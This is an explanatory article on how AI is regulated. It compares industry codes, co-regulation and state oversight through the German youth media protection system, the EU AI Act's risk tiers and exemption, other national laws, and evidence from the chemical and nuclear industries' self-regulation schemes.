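# Industry codes, state oversight and human supervision in the regulation of AI

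## Who writes the rules, who checks them and who can punish

The regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the rules that bind companies when they build, sell or use AI systems, and the means of enforcing those rules. Parliaments write some of the rules, and companies and trade associations write others as codes of conduct. Many rules combine the two approaches: parliament sets the aim in a statute and the industry fills in the detail. For certain uses, the law also requires a person to monitor the system while it runs. Governments and industries first tried these ways of dividing the work in finance, the press, broadcasting and environmental protection, and most of the vocabulary comes from those fields.

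### Three jobs

Regulation requires writing rules, checking whether companies follow them and punishing breaches. Schulz and Held (2002), in *Regulierte Selbstregulierung als Form modernen Regierens*, a study for the German government, separate the writing from the checking. Punishment should be treated separately too, because whoever checks often has little power to act on what they find. A trade association can reprimand or expel a member, but it has no power over a company that never joined. According to the Council of Europe's *Self- and Co-regulation*, the power to punish must stay with the state.

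Under self-regulation, companies write the rules, check compliance and punish violations themselves. Petra Buck-Heeb, a German law professor, gives an example in *Self-regulation in Private Law in Japan and Germany* (Baum, Bälz and Dernauer, eds., 2018). The central committee of the German banks voluntarily committed to giving every citizen a payment account and asked its members to carry this out, but most did not. Since June 2016 a statute has given every consumer in Germany the right to a basic account.

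Under state regulation, public authorities write the rules, check compliance and punish violations. Co-regulation is any arrangement in which the state and industry share these tasks. In one form, regulated self-regulation, industry makes and applies rules within a legal framework, and the state steps in when that fails. In another, enforced self-regulation, each company writes its own rules and the state punishes it for breaking them.

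| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Companies or their association | Companies or their association | Companies or their association, if anyone |
| Co-regulation: regulated self-regulation | An industry body, inside a legal frame | The industry body, under a regulator's eye | The industry body first, the state if that fails |
| Co-regulation: enforced self-regulation | Each company, with the regulator's approval | The company's own compliance staff, whom the regulator audits | The state |
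| State regulation | The state | The state | The state |

Writers disagree about what these terms mean. Just and Latzer (2004), in *Self- and Co-Regulation in the Mediamatics Sector*, classify arrangements by how deeply the state is involved, and call them co-regulation once they have a legal basis. Schulz and Held count even the ordinary market as a kind of self-regulation. They also report that Americans use "self-regulation" for a private organisation to which a federal agency has delegated the power to make and enforce rules, which is co-regulation by the table's test. A company and a lawyer who both praise "self-regulation" may therefore mean quite different things, so it is safer to ask who holds each of the three jobs.

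### Where the mixed forms come from

The case for sharing the work of regulation starts from complaints about "command and control", the critics' name for state rules backed by penalties. In *Decentring Regulation*, Black (2001) considers the label more a caricature than a description, but sorts the complaints usefully. The state may choose a crude instrument. It may know too little about an industry to find the cause of a problem, design a remedy or notice a breach. Officials may carry out the rule badly, or companies may not want to comply. Letting industry write the rules helps mainly with the lack of knowledge and does not make unwilling companies comply. Even with knowledge it helps only in part because, on the view Black sets out, no single party knows enough to solve a complex problem alone.

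German administrative lawyers took up the idea around 2000. Schulz and Held credit the term "regulated self-regulation" to Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, a law professor who became a judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. At a symposium for his sixtieth birthday, published as *Regulierte Selbstregulierung als Steuerungskonzept des Gewährleistungsstaates* (2001), the constitutional lawyer Dieter Grimm described the concept as the latest response to long-visible failings of state command. Schulz and Held wanted to develop it into a set of tools for legislators. They defined it as self-regulation that fits within a framework set by the state or has a legal basis. They noted that private organisations may write the rules and check compliance, or only check compliance with rules that the state has written.

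They also pointed out that German constitutional law limits the choice of arrangement. Some matters, such as broadcasts that violate human dignity, are too grave for the state to hand over. Others, such as good taste on television, are outside the state's authority, and only voluntary rules can govern them. For matters in between, the choice is open.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite focused on enforcement in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Under their version of enforced self-regulation, each company drafts rules for its own operations, and the regulator approves the draft or sends it back. A compliance unit inside the company does the daily checking and must tell the regulator if managers overrule it. A breach of the company's own rules counts as a breach of the law. The rules fit the business better than any general statute could, but the regulator has to read and approve a separate rulebook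 for every company, and each company has an incentive to draft loopholes.

The book is better known for its enforcement pyramid. At the base, the regulator persuades. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty, then prosecutes, and at the top it suspends or revokes the company's licence. It escalates only as far as the company's resistance requires, and eases off when the company cooperates. Most cases should end at the base, because a manager who expects a harsher step next has a reason to settle now. Starting with punishment would waste money and sour relations with companies that meant to comply anyway, while persuasion alone would suit companies that comply only when it serves their interests. A regulator that can only close a company down is also in a weak position, because nobody believes it will do so over a small breach.

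Ayres and Braithwaite drew a second pyramid for whole industries, with self-regulation at the base, enforced self-regulation above it and state command at the top. According to Scott's (2010) summary of this part of their argument in *Reflexive Governance, Regulation and Meta-Regulation*, the threat of more intrusive regulation makes self-regulation effective. By that reasoning, a voluntary code works best where the state could plausibly replace it with something worse for the companies.

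### A worked case: protecting minors from harmful media in Germany

Germany has run a full system of regulated self-regulation for television and online media since 2003. It is based on a treaty among the sixteen German states, available in English as the *Interstate Treaty on the protection of minors* (2016). The treaty bans some content outright, including Nazi propaganda, incitement to hatred and child pornography. Companies may offer other content that may impair the development of children below a certain age, but they must keep it away from those children, for instance by broadcasting it only after 11 p.m. or putting it behind a technical barrier. The treaty lets industry bodies make the first judgement about whether a given film would harm, say, a ten-year-old.

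An industry body must first apply for recognition to the Commission for the Protection of Minors in the Media (KJM), a panel of twelve experts from the states' media authorities and from state and federal youth authorities. The body must show that its examiners are independent and competent and that a large number of companies pay for it. It must hear a company before deciding, give reasons in writing, and have rules for sanctions and for reviewing its own decisions. The KJM can revoke recognition if the body's decisions don't meet the treaty's requirements. Four bodies hold recognition, one each for television, online services, film and computer games, according to the KJM's activity report, *11. Tätigkeitsbericht* (2025). The online body, FSM, has about 40 member companies, according to its June 2026 entry in the German parliament's Lobbyregister (2026).

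A broadcaster then submits a programme before showing it, and the body's examiners decide which ages and hours it is suitable for. The KJM may act against a broadcaster that followed the decision only if the body exceeded its margin of judgement (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). For online services, the KJM must first take the complaint to the body the service belongs to, and may step in only if the body's decision, or its failure to decide, falls outside that margin. When the KJM finds a breach, the media authority of the state concerned issues the order or fine. The scheme does not cover the banned content, and the regulator need not defer to anyone about it.

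A margin of judgement means more than one answer can be lawful, so the KJM may have to let a clearance stand even if it is convinced that the film is unsuitable for twelve-year-olds. Germany's Federal Administrative Court grants the KJM no such margin for its own assessments, so courts review the KJM's decisions more strictly than the KJM may review those of the industry body.

This gives companies a reason to join a recognised body. *Zum Beurteilungsspielraum der KJM bei der Bewertung von Jugendmedienschutzfragen* (2010), an article in a German media law journal, explains that a member may rely on its body's decision and has more protection from the regulator than a non-member. An authority that accuses a company of a breach must also tell it that it could join such a body and what legal benefits would follow.

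VGH München's *Medienaufsichtliche Beanstandung bei Beteiligung der Freiwilligen Selbstkontrolle nach Ausstrahlung einer Sendung* (2020) limits this protection to programmes that the television industry's body saw before broadcast. Otherwise a company could broadcast first and seek a favourable opinion once the regulator contacted it. The case concerned the television channel N24, which showed an episode of *Science of Stupid*, a series of amateur clips of failed stunts, on a Sunday morning in October 2015 and again on New Year's Day 2016. In February 2016 a KJM review group found the episode unfit for children under twelve. The industry's body examined it only afterwards. A first panel refused to clear it for daytime, but in May an appeals panel cleared it for viewers of twelve and over in the daytime schedule. The Bavarian media authority still issued a formal objection and charged a fee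 of 300 euros. N24 sued and lost, and in the September 2020 ruling the Bavarian higher administrative court refused to allow an appeal.

JusProg is a filter that reads age labels on websites and blocks pages unsuitable for the child using the device. FSM approved it, but the KJM declared the approval invalid in May 2019. *Administrative Court suspends KJM decision on 'JusProg' youth protection system* (Henrich, 2019) reports that the main reason was that the filter worked only in the Chrome browser on Windows PCs, while children mostly used phones and other devices. Websites that labelled their pages for the filter could meanwhile drop every other safeguard. In August, the Berlin administrative court suspended the KJM's decision in interim proceedings. The judges found that FSM had stayed within its margin because the treaty did not require a filter to work on every device. According to the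 Medienanstalt Rheinland-Pfalz's *Factsheet JusProg Eilentscheidung* (2019), JusProg kept its approval and websites with the right label were protected from action by the regulator for the time being. The KJM's chairman complained that children had no effective protection.

This margin was a defect for children with phones, but companies would have little reason to fund the industry body or submit anything to it if the regulator could overrule it whenever they disagreed. In JusProg, the judges measured FSM's decision against the treaty, which did not cover phones, so the KJM could not close that gap through supervision. Under such an arrangement, the legislator has to put the requirements it cares about most into the law itself, because the industry body decides whatever the law leaves open.

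### Two things that go by the name of oversight

The KJM's power over FSM is state oversight, in which a public authority can demand information, inspect, approve, fine or stop. People also use "oversight" for human supervision, in which a person watches an AI system at work and can override it or switch it off. The two are easy to confuse because both suggest that someone is watching the AI system, but either can exist without the other.

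Age ratings for apps show that state oversight and human supervision can exist separately. The draft *Sixth State Treaty on the amendment of state treaties on media law*, which revises the German youth protection treaty, requires app stores to use an automated rating system that comes from a recognised industry body and is itself recognised by the KJM, the regulator. This gives the regulator a say over the system, but the clause does not require a person to check each rating. In a country with no such law, an app store could have software propose every rating and an employee review each one and correct the bad ones. A person would then check every rating without any authority supervising the company. If managers told the employee to let violent games through, nobody outside the company would find out. The weakness of the German arrangement is that one absurd rating can reach thousands of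 children before anyone notices.

Under the draft, a rating by an industry body can displace the legal presumption that a film without official clearance is harmful, but not if the rating ultimately rests on an automated system. The KJM uses AI to help find online cases, but panels of people still decide them. Its online cases rose steeply, to 553 between March 2023 and February 2025, which it attributes to AI-assisted searching and a new reporting partnership.

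Both kinds of oversight appear in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that applies directly in all member states and attaches heavier duties to riskier uses. Most of its duties fall on providers, which develop an AI system or model and put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, which are organisations that use an AI system in their own work. For example, a software firm that sells a program for ranking job applicants is a provider, and an employer that uses the program is a deployer. A company that builds such a program and also uses it for its own hiring can be both. Public authorities can investigate and fine both providers and deployers. For uses as sensitive as hiring, the Act also requires "human oversight", which means that the provider must design the program so that a person can supervise it and the deployer must assign someone to do so.

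## How laws decide which uses of AI need more than a code

The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what they are for. A junk email filter and a program that ranks job applicants may both work by classifying text, but the Act places many binding duties on the ranking program and almost none on the filter. Legislators have to do this sorting before they can divide the work of writing rules, checking compliance and punishing violations between companies and the state.

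### The four tiers of the AI Act

Article 5 prohibits the practices in the top tier. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page for the public, lists nine. They include scraping the internet to build face recognition databases, inferring the emotions of employees or pupils, and predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of real people without their consent. Several bans have exceptions. For instance, an employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, but the system then counts as high-risk.

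The Act permits high-risk uses but attaches binding requirements to them. A system can be high-risk under Annex I, a list of EU product safety laws, if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product has to pass a check by an outside body. AI in a surgical robot is an example. A 2026 amendment narrowed this route, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act shows (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

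A system can also be classed as high-risk under Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the uses that the annex names are high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) draw fine distinctions between uses. A system that scores the creditworthiness of a private individual is high-risk, but one that scores a company from its balance sheet is not. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering is acting on its own behalf and not for the police, so its system falls outside the law enforcement category.

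These guidelines are not binding. The Act required the Commission to issue them by February 2026, but the draft appeared only in May, and *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, put the final version at the end of the year. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties themselves to December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I.

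The transparency duties of Article 50 come below the high-risk tier. A provider must design a chatbot so that people know they are talking to a machine, and must mark synthetic images, sound, video and text as artificial in a form that software can detect. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose them. These duties can apply on top of the high-risk ones. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers has to meet both.

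All other uses of AI are still subject to consumer and data protection law. Article 4 of the Act also obliges every provider and deployer to support the AI literacy of its staff, although since the 2026 amendment it need not guarantee any particular level. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026) therefore slightly overstates the case when it labels this tier "not regulated". Beyond these obligations, the Act relies on voluntary codes of conduct under Article 95. Member states and the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, encourage companies to draw up these codes, in which a company may promise to follow some of the high-risk requirements. The Act provides no fine for a company that declines to sign.

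### How a use gets onto the high-risk list

The Commission can add a use to Annex III by itself, but only within the eight existing areas and only if the use poses at least as much risk as those already listed. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can veto the addition within three months. Adding a ninth area would require new legislation.

Article 7(2) lists eleven unweighted criteria for judging the risk. None mentions industry codes, but several bear on whether a code could work, because they concern how easily people harmed by a system can notice the harm, complain about it and take their business elsewhere.

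One criterion is severity, which covers how intense the harm could be and whether it could reach many people or fall mainly on one group. An industry body usually improves its code after complaints. That is tolerable when the harm is a poor film recommendation, but bad when a faulty system can cut off thousands of people's benefits before anyone upholds the first complaint.

Reversibility matters for a similar reason, since companies can experiment more freely where they can undo their mistakes. But under the article, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible, so a provider can't defend a discriminatory system by pointing out that the victim may appeal.

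Dependence on the outcome concerns whether people can opt out. Someone who dislikes a music app's suggestions can delete the app, and the company loses a customer. A person claiming public benefits cannot choose another benefits office, and the software firm's customer is the office, not the claimant. The firm may lose nothing by treating claimants badly, so a code that relies on its concern for its reputation may do little to protect them.

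An imbalance of power weakens a code further. Article 7(2) mentions differences in status, authority, knowledge, economic circumstances and age. An employee may be afraid to object to the software that assesses them, and a child may not recognise a problem. Similarly, the German banks that ignored their association's promise of an account for every citizen risked little, because the people they turned away were not their customers.

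Wide use, sensitive data and evidence of past harm are all reasons for binding rules, and "documented allegations" to an authority can serve as evidence. A large benefit to individuals or society, however, can be a reason for caution about new burdens, and so can EU law that already prevents the harm or offers a remedy. A right to sue for damages does not count as such a remedy, presumably because it helps only after the harm and only those who can afford to sue.

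The Commission must also consider how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it, so human supervision is an argument for keeping a use off the list. Once the use is on the list, a provider cannot escape the high-risk tier by promising that an employee will look at every result. The European Commission states in its draft that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it does not change what the system is for.

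### The exemption that providers grant themselves

Under Article 6(3), a system that falls within a listed use but performs only a minor task there is not high-risk if it meets any one of four conditions. The Commission's draft gives examples of systems that meet these conditions and systems that do not.

| Condition | Can qualify | Cannot qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting university applications by the level of study applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" for the person deciding |
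| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed report | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Pointing out anomalies in a teacher's grading for a person to review | Deriving criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparing for an assessment | Showing a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the case |

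A system can never use the exemption if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability, health or performance at work. That rules out a large share of scoring tools. Any other system qualifies by meeting one condition, without a separate assessment of how dangerous it is. The Commission therefore wants the conditions read narrowly, so that they cover only systems that do not materially influence the decision.

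The provider applies this test to its own product. If it decides that the product qualifies for the exemption, the high-risk duties no longer apply to the provider or to any organisation that buys the system. One objection is that the company with the most to gain makes the decision. In Germany's youth protection system, by contrast, independent examiners at a recognised industry body make the first judgement. A wrong exemption may also go unnoticed, because providers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for bias, and a provider that wrongly exempts its system skips the check that might have exposed the mistake.

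The Act relies on later checks rather than having an authority approve every duplicate detector and file converter before sale, which would take a great deal of official time for little protection. A provider must document its reasons for the classification before the system goes on the market, give the document to the authorities on request, and register the system in a public EU database. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can re-examine the classification, order the provider to comply, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements.

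The registration duty was nearly dropped in 2026. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the reform proposals would have removed it as an excessive burden. The final European Union regulation kept it as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but cut two entries from the form, including a short summary of the provider's grounds for claiming the exemption. A journalist or a rejected applicant will still be able to see that a provider has exempted a system and which condition it relies on, but the provider has to give its reasoning only to an authority that asks for it. The safeguard therefore depends heavily on how often authorities ask. There is no record yet of how often they do, because the exemption matters only once the high-risk duties apply, in December 2027.

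### A spam filter, a hiring tool and a police camera

An ordinary spam filter falls in the lowest tier, so its provider can choose whether to sign a code of conduct. The filter is not a banned practice or a safety component, Annex III does not name it, and it neither talks to people nor generates content. The criteria of Article 7(2) support this result, since a user can recover a message from the junk folder and change provider if the filter makes too many mistakes. The filter stays in the lowest tier even if it hides an invitation to a job interview, because the classification depends on the purpose the provider gives the system, not on the worst possible outcome. If the provider sold the same filter to employers for screening out weak job applications, the filter would be high-risk.

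One of the Commission's examples is a tool that compares job applicants' CVs with a job description or past hiring data and produces a score or a list of the "top 5 candidates". Recruiters can review and override the list, but the system is still high-risk because the ranking is a main input to their decision and could rank women or people with disabilities lower. The exemption does not apply because ranking people involves evaluating them.

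Small changes to a recruitment product can change whether it is high-risk. Software that only converts CVs into another file format can use the exemption, as can software that writes a job advertisement from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has chosen. If the software chooses the qualifications itself and then scores CVs against them, it is high-risk. A tool that helps an applicant improve a CV is outside the category altogether, because the applicant, not the employer, controls it.

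Article 5 bans police from using live face identification in public places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes: to search for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; or to find a suspect in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The member state must first have passed a law permitting such use. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get permission for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without permission if they apply for it within 24 hours, but if it is refused they must stop at once and delete the data. No decision with adverse legal effects for a person may be based solely on the system's output. A police system that meets all these conditions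 is still classed as high-risk, so it must also meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

The law treats the same matching technique differently in other uses. If the police search recorded footage after a crime, the system is high-risk but not banned. A passport gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo on the passport chip is neither banned nor high-risk, because it only confirms that the traveller is who they claim to be. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, it becomes high-risk. These cases would be hard to separate under a law that regulated face recognition as a technology, which is the best argument for classifying systems by use.

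### Where other countries draw the line

South Korea's approach is the closest to Europe's. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, defines "high-impact" AI as systems that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields, including hiring, loan decisions, health care, energy and pupil assessment. As in Europe, companies have to work out whether their system is high-impact, but they can ask the science ministry to confirm. The act has no list of banned practices. Fines are capped at 30 million won, around 20,000 dollars, and the government said it would not impose them for at least the first year.

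Colorado's 2024 AI law defined its scope by the kind of decision an AI system affects. It covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as a person's job, loan, housing, insurance, schooling or medical care. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it. State legislators have changed the law repeatedly, first in August 2025, when they delayed its start from February to the end of June 2026, so the original text is a better guide to this approach than to companies' current duties. The European, South Korean and Colorado lists all include hiring, lending and education. Legislators seem to agree much more about which decisions are sensitive than about what companies should have to do.

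Japan has no list of AI uses that face stricter rules. Its 2025 act on promoting AI gives companies a general duty to cooperate with government policy and sets no penalties. The government can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and can offer guidance. Existing laws, such as those on privacy and medical devices, still apply. Under the AI act, a Japanese firm that sells a ranking tool is therefore in roughly the same position as a spam filter's provider in Europe, except that the government may investigate it.

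The United Kingdom has no general AI statute either. Under a 2023 government white paper, each existing regulator applies five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, in its own field. This works best where a strong regulator already exists, as in finance or medicines. A ranking tool is harder to assign to a regulator because no single one covers recruitment, though equality and data protection law apply. No change is imminent. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had indicated in late November that international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

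### One model, many uses

Sorting AI systems by use assumes that each system has a purpose somebody can state in advance. A spam filter does, but a large language model can be used both to summarise contracts and to compare job applicants.

The European Commission holds providers to how they present their products. If the sales material, instructions and terms describe a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, and the system as high-risk. Forbidding use in hiring in the terms of service does not help if the advertising shows a recruiter using the product. If a provider has properly excluded hiring and an employer uses the system to rank applicants anyway, the employer may take on the provider's duties because it has changed the system's purpose. This is a reasonable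 allocation of blame, but it may leave those duties with a small firm that has no access to the model's training data and little idea that its status has changed.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make the difficulty worse. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act assumes that a system's boundaries are clear when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides neatly between provider and deployer. They describe how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, the agent lost more than 1,000 dollars and gave away a games console. Annex III doesn't list running a vending machine, and the losses were trivial. But an agent with the same weaknesses could be choosing among job applicants the next day, without any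 new product having gone on sale. The Commission's draft partly addresses this by assessing linked systems, including agents, as a whole, so that a provider can't split a high-risk task into harmless-looking parts, but the assessment still has to start from an intended purpose.

European legislators had partly accepted the objection before the Act passed. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by risk alone, but during the negotiations Parliament and the Council added a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, with duties that depend on what a model can do. The 2026 ban on intimate images without consent also covers a general image generator whose provider never intended such pictures, if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them.

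Sorting AI by use still makes sense for hiring or credit, because the harm depends on the decision and on who is subject to it, and an employer or bank can be expected to know what it is using the software for. It works much less well against deliberate misuse, since a person who wants help with a cyberattack will not declare that purpose. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act contains relatively little on malicious use of agents, while the code of practice for general-purpose models requires extensive precautions against it.

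## When companies keep their own rules, and the record in older industries

The AI Act relies on voluntary codes for uses of AI in its lowest tier. A company that signs one must still decide whether to keep a rule once it becomes expensive. Economists model that decision as a weighing of costs. The model is crude, but it helps explain why a code in the American nuclear industry seems to have made plants safer while one in the chemical industry failed to cut pollution.

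### When it pays to break a promise

Suppose a rule obliges a company to test a product before selling it. A company that cares only about profit will comply if

*c* < *p*(*F* + *R*) + *L*

Here *c* is the cost of complying and *p* is the chance that someone discovers a breach. *F* is the penalty and *R* the loss of reputation, both of which the company suffers only if the breach is discovered. *L* is the part of the expected harm that the company itself bears, such as damage to its own factory. Compliance benefits society whenever *c* < *H*, where *H* is the whole expected harm, including harm to others. Self-regulation fails when *c* lies between the company's own expected loss from a breach and *H*, because the company then saves money by breaking a rule that is worth following.

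This example uses invented numbers, in millions of euros. The test costs 20. Skipping it causes an expected harm of 100, of which the company bears 5. The chance of discovery is 0.1, the loss of reputation would be 50, and the trade association cannot impose fines. The right side is then 0.1 × (0 + 50) + 5 = 10, so the company skips the test. A fine of 300 would raise the right side to 0.1 × (300 + 50) + 5 = 40, and the company would comply. Better inspection would also make the company comply, even without a fine. If *p* rises to 0.5, the right side is 0.5 × 50 + 5 = 30.

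The company complies only if the fine exceeds (*c* − *L*)/*p* − *R*. That threshold is 100 million when the chance of discovery is one in ten and 1,450 million when it is one in a hundred, so a penalty that looks severe may achieve little if nobody checks for violations.

The model doesn't account for the limit on what a company can lose. A firm worth 40 million can lose at most 40 million, not 350 million, so the right side drops to about 9 million. This matters most for disasters, where the harm can exceed any company's assets.

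It also treats *c* as fixed, although the cost of complying often depends on what competitors do. Perhaps only 5 million of the 20 million pays for the test, and the other 15 million is business lost to rivals that skip testing. If every rival has to test too, *c* falls to 5 million and the company complies even when the right side is only 10 million. So a rule can cost a company much less to follow when it also binds competitors than when the company adopts it alone.

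Finally, managers do not always weigh the gains and losses of following a rule. Some keep it because they think it is right, and others drift into breaking it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, a presidential commission looked at how dangerous industries manage their risks. A former BP engineer told the commission that the company pursued cost savings ferociously. "No one's ever asked to cut corners", he said, but it often ended up that way (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011, *Changing Business as Usual*).

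A scandal at one company can also damage its competitors' reputations, which gives companies a reason to police each other. But as Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, a shared reputation also creates problems. Each company would like the others to do the work of protecting it. A company with a bad record may join the scheme for cover, and members may stop making an effort once they have joined.

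### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry was already unpopular, and the share of the public with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association launched Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

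The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much, so a company could in principle satisfy it with a very small reduction. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the assessment. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it expelled none in the 1990s. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme imposed no fines, and outsiders had little chance of discovering a breach.

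In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether membership reduced pollution. American factories have to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency, so they could follow 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, including plants whose owners never joined. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and product line would normally emit, and compared each plant's emissions with that estimate.

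Companies that joined were dirtier for their size and sector than companies that stayed out, and they improved more slowly. After 1990, non-members sped up their reductions while members continued at roughly their old pace. When King and Lenox used a method that compares each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that method draws only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The data are therefore good evidence that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement, and much weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

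Companies choose whether to join, which complicates any comparison. A firm with old, dirty plants might join because it expects trouble, and its slow progress would have nothing to do with the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, if local regulators put pressure on Dow Chemical over a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member plant too, although nothing there has changed.

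Their final estimate, published in 2013, was that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, while plants in general were cutting theirs by about 4 percent a year. The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not help it clean up in Louisiana. That assumption is doubtful, but in this example the error would make the programme look better than it was.

The programme did better on accidents. The same two economists estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. A different statistical method gave a much smaller reduction, of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The inequality may explain why a code without penalties could prevent explosions but not pollution. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and is hard to hide, so *L* and *p* are both high.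 Toxic fumes mostly harm other people, who may never learn the source.

In 2005 the association introduced compulsory outside certification. Accredited auditors visit the headquarters and individual plants, and companies must renew the certificate every three years. This ought to have raised *p*, but *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but they probably would have detected a large one.

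The likeliest explanation is that the auditors were checking the wrong thing. According to a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, the certificate shows that a company has a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but not that its emissions have fallen to any particular level. Certification also had less to add by 2002, when the law covered 75 percent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988. Audits of management systems can evidently help in some settings, since the draft cites two careful studies in which plants certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, reduced pollution more than uncertified ones.

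The industry's own figures are more favourable. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6 percent fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017 and outside audits at nearly 1,200 facilities. Without comparable figures for non-members, it is hard to credit the programme with the fall. In the years that King and Lenox studied, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, and members did not cut theirs faster than non-members.

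### The nuclear operators who inspect each other

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power plant in 1979 put every American reactor operator in danger of losing its business. That December, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The title of Rees's standard history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes their situation well, because another serious accident at any plant could have ruined them all.

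INPO's checks are far more demanding than a questionnaire signed by a chief executive. The oil spill commission described them in 2011, when 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. A team of about 20 inspected each site every two years. Some were permanent staff, some were on loan from the industry for 18 months or more, and others came from rival operators for that one inspection. The team prepared for two weeks, then spent two weeks at the plant. INPO could recruit people who understood reactors because it paid salaries comparable to the industry's, which public agencies often can't afford.

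The institute then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president read out the grades to the 26 chief executives in a private room. Anyone whose plant had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, though no site had received one since the late 1980s. The public never saw the grades, but the industry's mutual insurer did, and charged well-rated plants lower premiums. An operator that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and none ever tried.

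INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can order a plant to close. From 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job, and the company's response did not satisfy INPO. INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant down, and a panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for restarting it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The oil spill commission regarded this as the moment the industry learned that INPO had real power.

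Nearly every term in the inequality therefore favoured compliance. Skilled inspectors made discovery likely, and a bad grade could cost a company money and end a manager's career. Operators also bore much of the harm themselves, since unsafe plants tend to be unreliable. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites an INPO executive who said that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about 10 million dollars. According to King and Lenox, Rees also pointed to the small number of companies, the weak competition between them and the NRC's role as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

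Emergency shutdowns became rarer and workers' exposure to radiation fell, but it is harder to say how much of this improvement INPO caused. All the operators joined at about the same time, so nobody can compare members with non-members, as in the chemical industry. Three Mile Island had also led to stricter state regulation, which could explain some of the improvement. The case for INPO rests on a plausible mechanism, a good safety record and incidents such as Peach Bottom. This evidence is statistically weaker than the studies that found fault with Responsible Care.

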